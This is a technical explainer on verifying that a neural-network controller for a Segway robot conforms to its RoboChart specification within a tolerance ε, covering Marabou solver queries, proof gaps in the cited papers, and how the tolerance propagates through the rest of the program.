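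The loosened copy must be able to choose one of the nearby values, just as the toy process SPEC could choose between motor.1 and motor.2. After the inputs 0.2 and 0.1, it may accept only angleOutputE.0.56. If it had to accept every value from 0.415 to 0.585, then N, which accepts one value and refuses the rest, would not refine it.

When tc contains all the output channels, as in the theorems that Attala and colleagues prove about networks, the new definition has the same effect as the old one. When tc is empty, nothing may vary, and conformance is ordinary refinement for any ε. Including only some of the output channels in tc is useful for controllers whose outputs are not all measurements. For example, a controller might output a motor speed in revolutions per minute and a gear from 1 to 5. A tolerance of 5 revolutions per minute is tiny, but under the 2023 definition the same 5 would apply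 to the gear, so N could output fifth gear where S requires first. If tc contains only the speed channel, N must output the gear that S requires.

Attala and colleagues point out that the 2025 relation can compare any RoboChart components, even if neither is a network. For example, an engineer could use it to compare two conventional controllers that run the same formula at different numerical precision. The definition in Attala's thesis also applies to any two reactive contracts, but it depends on the sets I and O, which are not part of the conformance statement. The 2025 statement includes the channels that may vary, so a reader can see from "conf(0.085, {angleOutputE})" what the tolerance covers.

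In principle, tc could include an input channel. If *anewError* were its only member and ε were 0.05, an output of 0.60 after the inputs 0.2 and 0.1 would pass, because S outputs exactly 0.60 after 0.25 and 0.1. This would tolerate errors in the sensor, whereas the York group is interested in errors in the network and keeps all inputs exact.

### A tolerance of zero

With a tolerance of zero, N should have no room to deviate, so conformance should be the same as refinement. This depends on whether a deviation of exactly ε is acceptable.

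The thesis uses the open interval (−ε, ε), so with ε = 0.085, a deviation of 0.0849 passes and one of exactly 0.085 fails. With ε = 0, the interval is empty, since it excludes even 0. The definition of seqapprox(ε) requires some r in the interval, so no output then approximates any output, including itself.

As a result, no controller with an output can satisfy conf(0) as the thesis defines it. Even S fails to conform to itself as soon as it has an output to send. Every process refines itself, so conf(0) is not ordinary refinement.

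This contradicts two of the thesis's lemmas. According to them, seqapprox(ε) and setapprox(ε) are reflexive for every non-negative ε, meaning that every sequence or set of inputs and outputs approximates itself. Both proofs choose a deviation of 0. In the first, the justification is that 0 lies in the open interval (−ε, ε), which is true only when ε is positive.

The closed interval [−ε, ε], which includes its end points, fixes the mistake. The proofs of reflexivity then work for every non-negative ε. At ε = 0, the interval contains only 0, so each output must match exactly and conf(0) is ordinary refinement. Requiring ε to be greater than zero would also fix the mistake, but refinement would no longer be a special case of conformance.

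The 2023 paper is inconsistent about whether a difference of exactly ε is allowed. In words, outputs may differ "by at most ε", which includes ε, but the theorem that prepares the definition for a solver has a strict inequality in its formula and a non-strict one in the explanation below it. In the 2025 paper, Attala and colleagues state explicitly that conformance uses a closed interval, and their theorem requires each network output to differ from the specified value by no more than ε.

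For positive tolerances, the choice between an open and a closed interval makes almost no difference. A network that passes with the open interval also passes with the closed one, and a network that passes with the closed interval at 0.085 passes with the open one at any larger tolerance. The two versions give different results only for a network whose largest deviation is exactly ε, such as one that outputs 0.585 where S outputs 0.5 when ε is 0.085.

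### Larger tolerances

If N conforms to S within 0.085, it also conforms within any larger tolerance, such as 0.1. A deviation between −0.085 and 0.085 also lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so two traces or two sets of acceptances that are close enough at the smaller tolerance are also close enough at the larger one. The same s and a therefore match a given behaviour of N at both tolerances.

The 2025 form gives a short proof. For ε ≤ ε′, the copy of S loosened by ε′ allows everything that the copy loosened by ε allows. This gives

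Approx(ε′, tc) S ⊑ Approx(ε, tc) S ⊑ N

and since refinement carries over from one step to the next, N refines the looser copy too. The same argument shows that adding channels to tc never turns a pass into a fail.

A given N and S usually have a threshold tolerance. The network conforms at every tolerance above it and at none below it. For the Segway network and the illustrative constants 0.88 and 0.1, the threshold was about 0.020, the largest gap anywhere in the input range. The solver Attala uses can't calculate this number, but Attala doesn't consider this a problem because the engineer only needs to know whether the network meets the chosen ε. An engineer who wants the threshold can narrow it down with repeated checks. If the network passes at 0.1 and fails at 0.05, the threshold lies between the two, and a check at 0.075 halves the range.

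Some networks have no threshold because they fail at every tolerance. Examples are a network that uses the wrong channel and one that copies S slightly wrongly on unbounded inputs. If S multiplies the error by 2 and N multiplies it by 2.01, their outputs differ by 0.01 for an error of 1 and by 10 for an error of 1,000. No fixed ε covers every possible error, so a claim of conformance needs a bounded input range, such as the 0 to 1 that the York group assumes for the Segway.

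A larger tolerance is easier to meet but guarantees less. Suppose all outputs of S lie between 0 and 1. A network that ignores its inputs and always outputs 0.5 conforms to S within 0.5, provided it uses the right channels in the right order. At a tolerance of 1, any network with outputs between 0 and 1 conforms if its events occur in the right order. The York group's tolerance of 0.085 is much stricter, but it is still 8.5 per cent of the range and 17 per cent of an output of 0.5.

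### Outputs in different units

Every version of the definition uses the same ε for all the outputs it covers. This is an issue for a controller that sets both a speed in metres per second and a steering angle in degrees, because the same number would be the tolerance for both. It doesn't affect the Segway's angle controller, which has only one output.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and N is off by at most 0.4 metres per second and 2 degrees. N fails because of the angle, although 2 degrees may be harmless and 0.4 metres per second may be dangerous for a slow robot. If the engineer rewrites S and N to give the angle in radians, the 2 degrees become about 0.035 and N passes. The robot would move exactly as before, but the tolerance on the angle has grown from half a degree to half a radian, or nearly 29 degrees.

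One solution is to put all outputs on a common scale. If speeds run from 0 to 2 metres per second and angles from −30 to 30 degrees, and the software maps both ranges to 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.085 allows differences of 0.17 metres per second and 5.1 degrees. The choice between degrees and radians no longer matters, because the range changes along with the unit. However, if the engineer declares speeds of up to 4 metres per second, the same tolerance allows a difference of 0.34 metres per second, even if the robot never drives that fast.

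The York group's network component normalises values internally but converts its outputs back to the software's units before the comparison with S, so the specification itself has to use the common scale.

An engineer also cannot get separate tolerances by proving conformance twice, once with only the speed channel in tc and once with only the steering channel. Each proof requires the other output to be exact, so a network that is slightly off in both would fail both times. Replacing the single ε with a list of tolerances, one per channel, would solve this directly. The definition of Approx would hardly change, and the arguments about zero and larger tolerances would apply to each channel separately.

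The existing definition can produce the same effect if the engineer chooses units to match the tolerances. For example, if the speed may be off by 0.1 metres per second and the angle by 3 degrees, S and N can express speeds in units of 0.1 metres per second and angles in units of 3 degrees. An ε of 1 then allows exactly these deviations.

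## How is conformance proved for every input?

A proof of conformance must cover every trace that N can produce, and there are infinitely many because the inputs are real numbers. Attala and colleagues first reduce the comparison of traces and acceptances to an inequality between numbers. They then divide the input range into small cells and use Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to search each cell for a violation.

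### From traces to one inequality

N conforms to S if N refines the loosened version of S. For reactive contracts, this means comparing the contracts part by part. Both preconditions are "true", so only the waiting and final conditions matter. Attala derives one verification condition from each:

- Whenever N is waiting, S could be waiting after a trace within ε of N's, with acceptances within ε of N's.
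- Whenever N has completed a cycle, S could have completed one with a trace within ε of N's.

The second condition leaves out acceptances because a process that has finished its cycle is no longer waiting for anything. For the angle controller, the two conditions cover four situations:

| What N is doing | What S must be able to do | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for *anewError* | Wait for *anewError* | Nothing |
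| Waiting for *adiff* | Wait for *adiff* after the same error | Nothing |
| Waiting to send its output | Wait to send some y after the same inputs | N's output is within ε of y |
| Finished with the cycle | Finish after the same inputs and the output y | N's output is within ε of y |

The table has no rows for the network's internal events, because a process never waits for a hidden event.

A controller with several outputs adds a row for each one. When N is waiting to send its third output, the first two must already be within ε, and the third must be too. The row for the completed cycle covers all the outputs, so the same inequality for every output is enough. In their 2025 paper, Attala and colleagues state the result as a theorem. N conforms to S within ε if

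|Nᵢ(x) − yᵢ| ≤ ε

for every combination of inputs x, every combination of outputs y that p allows for x, and every output number i. (The predicate p is the part of S's contract that links outputs to inputs.) Nᵢ(x) is the network's i-th output on the software's own scale.

The inequality contains no events, traces or refusals. Attala's thesis derives an earlier version of the inequality from the contracts in about 40 pages of small logical steps.

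### Specifications that allow several outputs, or none

The inequality requires N's output to be close to every output that S allows, whereas conformance requires it to be close to only one of them. Suppose S allows any value from 0 to 1, and N always outputs 0.5. N refines S, so it conforms at any tolerance. But S also allows 0, which is 0.5 away from N's output, so the inequality fails for every tolerance ε below 0.5. Similarly, if S allows steering around an obstacle at either 30 or −30 degrees, a network that always steers at 30 would need a tolerance of 60 degrees to satisfy the inequality.

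The inequality is therefore sufficient for conformance but not necessary. An exact condition would require, for every x, *some* allowed y whose values are all within ε of N's. For the obstacle, with a tolerance of 5 degrees, an engineer could have a solver search for an output outside both permitted intervals, which means below −35, between −25 and 25, or above 35.

The angle controller's formula gives exactly one output for each pair of inputs, so "every allowed output" and "some allowed output" mean the same thing, and the inequality is both necessary and sufficient.

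Another problem is that the theorem is false if p allows no output for some input. The inequality then has nothing to compare N with, so it holds whatever N does. But S has no trace with that input, so a network that accepts it doesn't conform. The mistake is in a step of Attala's proof that replaces "there is an allowed output such that" with "for all allowed outputs". This makes a condition stronger only if at least one allowed output exists.

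This case can occur in practice because the theorem takes both inputs and outputs from a set called Value, which for the Segway is the range from 0 to 1. With P = 2 and D = 1, an error of 0.8 and a change of 0.1 give 1.7, which is outside the range. No y in Value satisfies the formula, so a network could output anything for these inputs and still pass. Adding the condition that p allows at least one output for every input would repair the theorem. For a formula, the output range only needs to be wide enough to include all its results.

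### Checking the Segway network by hand

The inequality still covers infinitely many inputs. For a ReLU network as small as the Segway's, six of them are enough.

For inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden node never outputs zero, so only the output node can switch between the two halves of its ReLU function. The square of possible inputs therefore has two parts. In a small triangle near the origin, the network outputs 0. Everywhere else it computes about 0.9147 × error + 0.0989 × change − 0.0144. S is a linear formula too, so the difference between N and S is a flat surface over each part, and a flat surface over a polygon is always highest and lowest at corners. The two parts have six corners between them. With the illustrative constants P = 0.88 and D = 0.1, the values are:

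| Error | Change | S | N | N − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0157 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 | −0.014 |
| 0 | 0.1451 | 0.015 | 0 | −0.015 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.085 | −0.015 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.019 |

No deviation in the square exceeds 0.0204, less than a quarter of the York group's tolerance.

This method doesn't scale to large networks. Each ReLU node either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 50 such nodes has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of node states, more than 10¹⁵. Solvers such as Marabou are designed to rule out most combinations without checking each one.

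### Dividing the inputs into cells

Marabou takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a region of outputs, and searches for an input in the first region that gives an output in the second. It returns either such an input or UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"), which means that none exists. An engineer describes a violation of conformance as the search target, so an UNSAT result proves conformance for every input in the region. Attala and colleagues chose Marabou after a comparison in which it proved a set of properties twice as fast as 13 other tools.

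A violation depends on S as well as N, and the output of S changes with the input. According to the 2023 paper, Marabou cannot handle a statement about all values in a set of real numbers, so the York group approximates. It divides the range of each input into intervals. A cell combines one interval from each input, and for the Segway it is a small square. Within each cell, the group replaces the output of S with constants, so the query contains only fixed bounds.

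Other solvers accept queries of this form. Attala names NNV and ERAN, which can also handle networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid.

The constants come from two corners of the cell. Let *lo* be the corner where every input has its lowest value and *hi* the corner where every input has its highest, and write F(x) for the output of S. If F increases with every input, then for all x in the cell

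F(lo) ≤ F(x) ≤ F(hi)

Let ω be F(hi) − F(lo), the amount by which S varies over the cell. For example, with P = 2 and D = 1, F is 2x₁ + x₂. In the cell where the error runs from 0.20 to 0.21 and the change from 0.10 to 0.11, F(lo) is 0.50 and F(hi) is 0.53, so ω = 0.03.

### Which corner belongs in which bound?

In 2023, Attala and colleagues had Marabou search each cell for an input with

N(x) ≤ F(lo) − ε or N(x) ≥ F(hi) + ε

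If Marabou finds none, N(x) lies between F(lo) − ε and F(hi) + ε. Subtracting F(x) shows how far N can be from S:

N(x) − F(x) < F(hi) − F(x) + ε ≤ ω + ε

F(x) − N(x) < F(x) − F(lo) + ε ≤ ω + ε

So the 2023 query proves only that the deviation is less than ε + ω, although the tolerance is ε. Suppose a network outputs 0.61, which is F(hi) + 0.08, throughout the example cell. With ε = 0.085, the query checks for outputs of at most 0.415 or at least 0.615, so the network passes. But S outputs 0.50 at the lower corner, so the network deviates by 0.11 there, which is more than ε.

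The 2025 version exchanges the corners and adds a small number δ. Attala and colleagues now search for an input with

N(x) ≤ F(hi) − ε − δ or N(x) ≥ F(lo) + ε + δ

If none exists, the same subtraction gives

N(x) − F(x) < F(lo) − F(x) + ε + δ ≤ ε + δ

F(x) − N(x) < F(x) − F(hi) + ε + δ ≤ ε + δ

The deviation is now less than ε + δ, without the variation ω. In effect, N must be close to every value that S takes in the cell, including its value for the given input. In the example, N has to stay between 0.445 and 0.585 (ignoring δ), so Marabou would report the output of 0.61 as a violation.

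Attala's thesis gives a third version. In the statement of Lemma 4.1, both bounds use the lower corner, F(lo) − ε and F(lo) + ε, but the last line of the proof has F(lo) − ε and F(hi) + ε, as in the 2023 paper. The upper bound in the statement is correct, because it keeps N from being more than ε above S, but the lower bound allows N to be up to ε + ω below S.

| Query | Outputs that pass in the example cell | Largest deviation that can pass |
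|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper and last line of the thesis proof | 0.415 to 0.615 | ε + ω = 0.115 |
| Lemma 4.1 as stated | 0.415 to 0.585 | ε + ω = 0.115 |
| 2025 paper | 0.445 to 0.585 | ε + δ, or about 0.085 |

The proof in the thesis goes wrong where it replaces F(x) with its values at the corners. This step depends on F being increasing and produces a weaker condition, but Attala presents the two conditions as equivalent and cites "propositional logic" as the reason.

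The interval formula in the 2023 paper and the thesis also has a slip. The intervals run from min + n × c to min + (n + 1) × c, where c is a natural number and n goes from 0 to c. So c sets both the number of intervals, which is c + 1, and the width of each one. Taken literally, the formula allows no interval narrower than 1, which is the whole range of a Segway input.

The mistake in the corners matters less when the cells are small. With P = 0.88, D = 0.1 and intervals of 0.01, ω is 0.0098, so the 2023 query with ε = 0.085 would still prove a tolerance of 0.095.

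### The price of the sound query

The 2025 query can reject a network that conforms. A network with N(x) = F(x) everywhere outputs F(hi) at the upper corner, but Marabou compares this with F(lo) + ε + δ, so the network passes only if ω < ε + δ. If ω is at least 2(ε + δ), the two regions that count as violations meet or overlap, and no network can pass.

For F = 2x₁ + x₂, ω is three times the width of an interval. With ε = 0.085, the intervals must be narrower than about 0.0283, so each input needs at least 36 intervals.

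A real network needs narrower intervals, because its own deviation uses up part of the tolerance. For the Segway network with P = 0.88 and D = 0.1, where the largest true deviation is about 0.020, the worst cell is the one with the highest errors and the lowest changes. Comparing N at its upper corner with S at its lower corner gives the smallest tolerance that the query can prove:

| Intervals per input | Cells | Smallest provable tolerance |
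|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.118 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.021 |

With ten intervals per input, the proof fails at a tolerance of 0.085, even though the network's error never exceeds a quarter of that tolerance. The proof succeeds with sixteen intervals per input.

Splitting each of d inputs into k intervals makes k^d cells. With 100 intervals per input, two inputs give 10,000 cells and ten inputs give 10²⁰. Because every input contributes to ω, a controller with more inputs usually also needs narrower intervals.

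An engineer can save some of this work by using cells of different sizes. Attala and colleagues require only that every value of every input lies in some interval, so a proof could start with large cells and divide only the ones that fail.

### Why the query needs δ

Conformance permits deviations up to and including ε, so a violation is a deviation greater than ε. Marabou can search for deviations of at least a given value, but not for deviations strictly greater than it. Attala and colleagues therefore search for deviations of at least ε + δ, where δ is a tiny positive number.

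This lets a network pass if it is off by slightly more than ε but less than ε + δ. With ε = 0.085 and δ = 0.000001, the queries prove a tolerance of 0.085001, but the theorem states 0.085. The difference doesn't matter in practice for a Segway, but a formal proof shouldn't have it. An engineer who needs 0.085 can run the queries with ε = 0.084999. Removing δ would also work, because a network would then pass only if every deviation were below 0.085. The only drawback is that a network with a deviation of exactly 0.085 would fail.

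### Why F must be monotonic

The two corners give the lowest and highest outputs of S in a cell only if F increases with every input. For example, a controller with one input might have the output |2x − 1|, which falls to 0 at x = 0.5 and then rises. In the cell from 0.45 to 0.55, F is 0.1 at both ends, so ω appears to be 0. A network that outputs 0.1 throughout the cell passes the query at any tolerance, even though it differs from F by 0.1 at x = 0.5.

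Attala and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem for Marabou to inputs with a bounded range and a monotonic F. Their formula works only for increasing functions, although "monotonic" usually includes decreasing ones too. For instance, if F is x₁ − x₂, it has the same value at the corner of a square cell where both inputs are lowest and the corner where both are highest, but S varies by 0.02 over a cell of width 0.01. The lowest value is at the corner with the lowest x₁ and the highest x₂, so the engineer has to swap the ends of the x₂ interval.

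The derivation requires only a lower and an upper bound on F in the cell. For a controller that isn't monotonic, an engineer could calculate these bounds another way and use them in place of F(lo) and F(hi).

### Are cells necessary for a linear controller?

The angle controller can be verified without the cells because its formula is linear, and a ReLU network can calculate a linear formula exactly. An engineer can therefore add S to the network and use the solver to check the difference directly.

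The extended network has three layers. Besides the original hidden node, the first layer has two nodes that copy the inputs, since ReLU leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. The second layer calculates N's output and copies the inputs again. The last layer has two nodes:

above = max(0, N(x) − P × error − D × change)

below = max(0, P × error + D × change − N(x))

Either *above* or *below* is always zero, and the other is the size of the deviation. An engineer can use Marabou to search the whole square of inputs for a value of *above* that is at least ε, and then do the same for *below*. If both searches return UNSAT, every deviation is less than ε. This takes two queries instead of 10,000, and the variation ω no longer matters because the solver compares N and S at the same input. The queries have the same form as before, with fixed bounds on the inputs and on an output.

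The extended network has eight nodes instead of two. For a large N, searching the whole input range could take much longer than searching one cell, so dividing the range might still speed up the search, but a coarse division could no longer make a good network fail.

The same construction works for any S that a ReLU network can compute exactly, such as a linear formula with upper and lower limits on its output. It doesn't work for a curved F, for which the York group's cells are useful.

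### The Segway result

In their 2025 paper, Attala and colleagues use 100 intervals and a δ of 10⁻⁶ for the Segway proof, with all values between 0 and 1. They report an ε of 0.085 and conclude that they have verified the network with Marabou and Isabelle.

They state the condition with the symbols P and D. If the proof used the weights printed in the thesis, those weights limit the values of P and D. For an error of 1 and a change of 0, N outputs 0.900 and S outputs P, so P must be between 0.815 and 0.985 for the outputs to be within 0.085 of each other. For an error of 0 and a change of 1, N outputs 0.085 and S outputs D, so D can be at most 0.170. When both inputs are 1, N outputs 0.999, so P + D must be between 0.914 and 1.084. The illustrative values P = 0.88 and D = 0.1 meet all three conditions.

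The number of cells the proof covers is less clear. With 100 intervals for each of two inputs, there are 10,000 pairs. The 2023 paper and the thesis explicitly require a query for every pair, but the condition printed in 2025 uses a single index i and applies both P and D to the ends of the same interval. The accompanying text also describes one query "for every interval". Taken literally, this gives 100 queries, which cover only the cells on the diagonal of the square, where the error and the change lie in the same interval. These cells make up 1 per cent of the square.

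Queries on the diagonal alone would miss serious mistakes. Suppose a network swapped its inputs and computed 0.1 × error + 0.88 × change. Its output would be correct whenever the two inputs are equal, and its lowest and highest outputs in each diagonal cell would match those of S, so it would pass all 100 queries. But for an error of 1 and a change of 0, it would output 0.1 where S requires 0.88.

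The single index may be a misprint, as the general theorem in the same paper has similar problems with its indices. The theorem gives F one number for each interval, when F takes one for each input, and it omits the condition that x lies in the cell. The paper doesn't report how many queries the group ran. That number doesn't affect the result for the published weights, since anyone who knows P and D can repeat the six-point check by hand, but it would determine whether there was a proof for a larger network.

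### What to do with a counterexample

If a query fails, Marabou returns the input that caused the failure. Attala and colleagues suggest using it to retrain the network. The engineer can use S to calculate the correct output for this input and add the pair to the training examples. Retraining may change all the weights, so cells that passed before need checking again.

Before retraining, the engineer should compare N and S at the input that Marabou found, because a failure reported by the 2025 query can be a false alarm. With ten intervals per input, for example, Marabou might report the input with an error of 1 and a change of 0.1. The Segway network outputs 0.910 there, which is 0.118 above the output of S at the lower corner of the cell, 0.792. But at the reported input itself, S outputs 0.890, which differs from the network's output by only 0.020. In this case, the engineer should divide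 the cell further instead of retraining the network.

The 2023 query never gives a false alarm of this kind, because an output of at least F(hi) + ε is at least ε above every value S takes in the cell, and an output below F(lo) − ε is more than ε below every such value. An engineer could therefore use the 2023 query to find real mistakes in coarse cells, and the 2025 query to prove that none remain.

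### What a certificate would add

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. An UNSAT result is harder to trust, because a bug could make the solver miss a violation. A certificate records the solver's proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

For a ReLU network, the proof can consist of a few cases, each ending in a contradiction between linear inequalities. Take the cell with errors from 0.20 to 0.21 and changes from 0.10 to 0.11, and the constants P = 0.88 and D = 0.1. S outputs 0.186 at the lower corner, so an output that is too high would have to be at least 0.271. If either node of the network outputs zero, the final output is 0, which is below 0.271. If both nodes are active, the output is 0.9147 × error + 0.0989 × change − 0.0144. Since the error is at most 0.21 and the change at most 0.11, the output is at most 0.9147 × 0.21 + 0.0989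 × 0.11 − 0.0144 ≈ 0.189, which is also below 0.271. A certificate would list the cases and the multipliers (here 0.9147 and 0.0989), and the checker would only have to multiply, add and compare.

Attala and colleagues note that Marabou can produce certificates automatically, and that the general-purpose solvers CVC4 and CVC5 could help reconstruct them in Isabelle. They describe this as progress towards integrating Marabou with Isabelle, so the two were not yet integrated in 2025. Until they are, the Isabelle proof has to rely on Marabou's results.

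Certificates would show only that the solver answered each query correctly, not that the queries used the right corners or covered every cell. For example, 100 certificates for the diagonal cells would leave the other 9,900 unchecked. A complete proof in Isabelle would also have to show that the intervals cover the whole input range, that every combination of intervals has a certificate, and that S stays within the bounds used in each cell.

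## Does the tolerance hold for the rest of the robot's software?

A proof of conformance covers only one component, the neural network. But the engineer may have derived its specification S from an earlier model, and other components will act on the network's output. Whether the tolerance ε still holds for the earlier model or the whole program depends on how S relates to that model and how the other components use the output.

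### Conformance to an earlier specification

Suppose S refines an earlier, less detailed specification, S₀. According to a theorem that Attala and colleagues stated in 2023, a network N that conforms to S within ε also conforms to S₀ within the same ε.

For example, S₀ might let a robot steer either −30 or 30 degrees around an obstacle, while S always steers 30. If N steers 28 degrees, it conforms to S within 5 degrees. S₀ allows 30 degrees too, so N also conforms to S₀ within 5 degrees.

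The general argument is just as short. Every behaviour of N is within ε of some behaviour of S, and every behaviour of S is also a behaviour of S₀. With Approx(ε) S for the copy of S whose outputs may vary by up to ε, this gives

Approx(ε) S₀ ⊑ Approx(ε) S ⊑ N

N can differ from S₀ in only two ways: it may settle choices that S₀ leaves open, and its outputs may be off by up to ε. An implementation that exactly refines N also conforms to S within the same tolerance ε.

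We cannot apply the theorem directly to the Segway's original program, because the angle controller there is only an operation, with no events of its own for N to match. The refinement that turned the controller into a separate component relates two complete programs, so we first need to know that the complete program with N conforms to the complete program with S.

### Three controllers, each 0.08 apart

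Conformance at a fixed tolerance ε is not transitive. Suppose ε is 0.085 and, for the same inputs, S outputs 0.50, another controller M outputs 0.58, and N outputs 0.66. Then M conforms to S and N conforms to M, but N does not conform to S because their outputs differ by 0.16.

An engineer could create such a chain by retraining a network repeatedly and comparing each version only with the previous one. After 12 versions, the deviation from S could reach 12 × 0.085 = 1.02, more than the whole range from 0 to 1. Comparing every version directly with S avoids this.

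Along a chain, the tolerances add. If M conforms to S within ε₁ and N conforms to M within ε₂, then N conforms to S within ε₁ + ε₂. For any trace of N, M has a trace with the same inputs and with outputs at most ε₂ away. For that trace of M, S has one with the same inputs and with outputs at most ε₁ away. At each output,

|N − S| ≤ |N − M| + |M − S| ≤ ε₂ + ε₁

and the same inequality covers the outputs that the processes are waiting to send. The sum is a worst case. If N output 0.50 in the example, its deviation from M would cancel M's deviation from S. The theorem about earlier specifications is the case where one of the two tolerances is zero.

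The rule is also useful for the step from a network's model to its code. Attala's Java, C++ and Python versions of the Segway network differed by at most 0.000001 on the test values. If the C++ program stayed that close to N for every input, it would conform to S within 0.085001.

In the thesis, Attala notes that conformance is neither transitive nor antisymmetric. It is not antisymmetric because two different controllers can conform to each other, as controllers that output 0.50 and 0.56 do within a tolerance of 0.085. Attala concludes that the relation cannot be used to compare networks with each other and "is not compositional, in general".

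The conclusion about networks is too strong. The definition applies to any two contracts, including those of two networks, and the tolerances along a chain of comparisons can be added up. But conformance within a fixed tolerance is not an ordering, because even if each network in a chain conforms to the next within that tolerance, the first need not conform to the last within it.

### Two meanings of "compositional"

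The 2025 paper by Attala and colleagues and the thesis deal with different kinds of composition, so the paper can rely on "the compositionality of conformance" even though this seems to contradict the thesis.

The 2025 paper shows that a proof about one cycle also holds for the endless loop, with the same ε, because neither component has a memory. If the two components' traces match in one cycle and again in the next, joining each component's traces end to end gives two longer traces with the same inputs and with every output still within ε.

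The statement in the thesis makes sense if it refers to combining a component with different components. *The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2017) proves that, for components with inputs and outputs, composition preserves exact refinement, and that refinement is equivalent to substitutability, the ability of one component to take another's place. In their 2024 talk, Attala and colleagues also describe their result as substitutability, but with a guaranteed error bound. That bound applies to the network's own outputs, and the components that receive them can increase the error.

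Attala and colleagues also report in 2025 that they used Isabelle to prove key properties characterising conformance as a simulation relation. In a simulation, whenever one system takes a step, the other can take a corresponding step, after which the two still match. For example, when N sends 0.56, S can send 0.50, and both are then ready for the next inputs. This result also relates only two components, so it does not limit what a third component does with the output. Nor does it make conformance transitive at a fixed ε, since matching N with M and M with S within ε guarantees a match between N and S only within 2ε.

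Elsewhere, "compositional" can mean that an engineer can calculate a whole system's tolerance from its parts' tolerances. *Compositional Abstraction-based Synthesis for Interconnected Systems* (2020) allows a mismatch of up to δ between connected parts. When simplified versions replace the parts, the allowed mismatch grows to μ + δ + ε, where μ and ε are the tolerances relating each part to its simplified version. The relation between the parts still gives a relation between the whole systems, but with larger numbers.

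### From the network to the whole program

Daggitt (2026) describes a system with a neural controller as three nested layers: the network, the conventional software around it, and the physical world around both. The safety property that matters is a property of the whole system. Conformance covers only the network, and the next step is to extend it to the software.

Let C[N] be the robot's program with the network in place, and C[S] the same program with the conventional controller. RoboChart's formal meaning combines components by running them in parallel, renaming their channels and hiding their internal connections. All of these operations preserve refinement, so from the fact that N refines the loosened S it follows that

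C[Approx(ε) S] ⊑ C[N]

Any property that holds for every behaviour of the program with the loosened S therefore also holds for the program with N, whatever the other components do. So an engineer can show that the program with N has a property by proving it for the program with the loosened S.

Often, though, the engineer already has a proof about C[S] and wants to reuse it. The loosened program must then stay close to the original, and refinement doesn't guarantee that.

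In the Segway program, the tolerance applies to *angleOutputE*, a channel that connects two controllers. RoboChart's description of the complete program hides such connections. The visible events are the sensor readings and the calls to the hardware, such as *setLeftMotorSpeed*. A tolerance for the whole program therefore has to apply to the motor speeds in these calls, and its size depends on what the main program does with the network's output.

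### Multipliers, totals and thresholds

Suppose again that S outputs 0.50 and N outputs 0.56, a difference within the tolerance of 0.085. The table shows what happens when four different components receive this output.

| What the next component does | Result with S | Result with N | Tolerance for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the value on to the motor | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.085 |
| Multiplies it by 3 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 0.255 |
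| Adds it to a running total, after 100 such cycles | 50 | 56 | 8.5, and growing |
| Sends *alarm* if it exceeds 0.55, otherwise passes it on | motor.0.50 | alarm | None |

If a component multiplies the network's output by 3, the tolerance grows from ε to 3ε. More generally, if a component's result never changes by more than K times the change in its input, the tolerance becomes at most Kε, which is smaller than ε when K is below 1. When several such components run in a row, their factors multiply, so a factor of 3 followed by a factor of 2 gives a tolerance of at most 6ε. An engineer who needs the final result to be within 0.085 would then have to prove that the network conforms within about 0.014.

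N and S have no memory, but the rest of the program may. If it keeps a running total, that total includes every earlier deviation, so after n cycles the two totals can differ by nε. A running total therefore has no fixed K, and no single tolerance covers an endless run.

A threshold causes a different kind of failure. With S, the component sends 0.50 to the motor, and with N it sends *alarm*. These events are on different channels, so the program with N does not conform to the program with S at any tolerance. Making the network more accurate, and so ε smaller, narrows the band of outputs in which this can happen but doesn't eliminate it. If S outputs 0.549 and N outputs 0.551, the component still takes different branches.

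If S never outputs a value within ε of the threshold, the next component always takes the same branch with N as with S. Otherwise, the engineer can change that component's specification to allow either branch near the threshold. For a threshold of 0.55 and an ε of 0.085, the specification would allow both *alarm* and the motor command when the value is between 0.465 and 0.635. If S's output is outside this range, N's output is on the same side of 0.55, so both programs send *alarm* above the range and the motor command below it. The engineer then decides explicitly whether the robot can tolerate a late or early alarm.

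Attala and colleagues don't give general rules for such cases. In 2025, they listed the propagation of imprecision among the directions for future research.

### Why the tolerance survives in the Segway

The Segway's main program also has a threshold, maxAngle, and stops both motors when the tilt reading from a sensor exceeds it. This check doesn't use the angle controller's output, so the programs with N and S take the same branch for the same sensor readings. The counters that determine when the speed and rotation controllers run don't depend on that output either.

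When the tilt is within the limits, the main program calculates

left motor speed = angle output + speed output − rotation output

right motor speed = angle output + speed output + rotation output

The angle output enters each sum with a factor of 1, so each motor speed is off by at most ε. The two programs otherwise make the same calls in the same order. For the same sensor readings, the complete program with N therefore conforms to the complete program with S within ε, provided that the tolerance applies to both motor speeds. This closes the gap in applying the theorem about earlier specifications. Since the program with the separate angle controller refines the original one, the program with the network also conforms to the original program within ε. (On a real Segway, the motors affect the next sensor readings, which this comparison leaves out.)

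Both motor speeds are off by the same amount, so the difference between them, which makes the robot turn, stays exact. If a network replaced the rotation controller instead, an error of 0.085 could change that difference by 0.17, because the right speed minus the left speed is twice the rotation output. If networks replaced all three controllers, each with an error of up to 0.085, each motor speed could be off by 0.255.

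### The motor-speed property

Attala and colleagues proved that the original Segway software sets both motors to P times the reading on *angle* when that reading is between −maxAngle and maxAngle, P is not zero, and all the other constants in the three controllers are zero. With these constants, the speed and rotation outputs are 0 and the angle controller's output does not depend on the change in error, so both sums reduce to P × angle.

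Attala and colleagues write that they can obtain the same result for the version with the network, "although we need to accept a tolerance for the values set". They base this on the conformance of the angle controller alone, which is enough here because the main program only adds the controller's output to other numbers and doesn't branch on it. The thesis gives the tolerance as ε, so the motor values are within ε of P × angle instead of equal to it. With P = 0.95 and a reading of 0.4, the original program sets both motors to 0.38, and the program with the network may set both to the same value, anywhere from 0.295 to 0.465.

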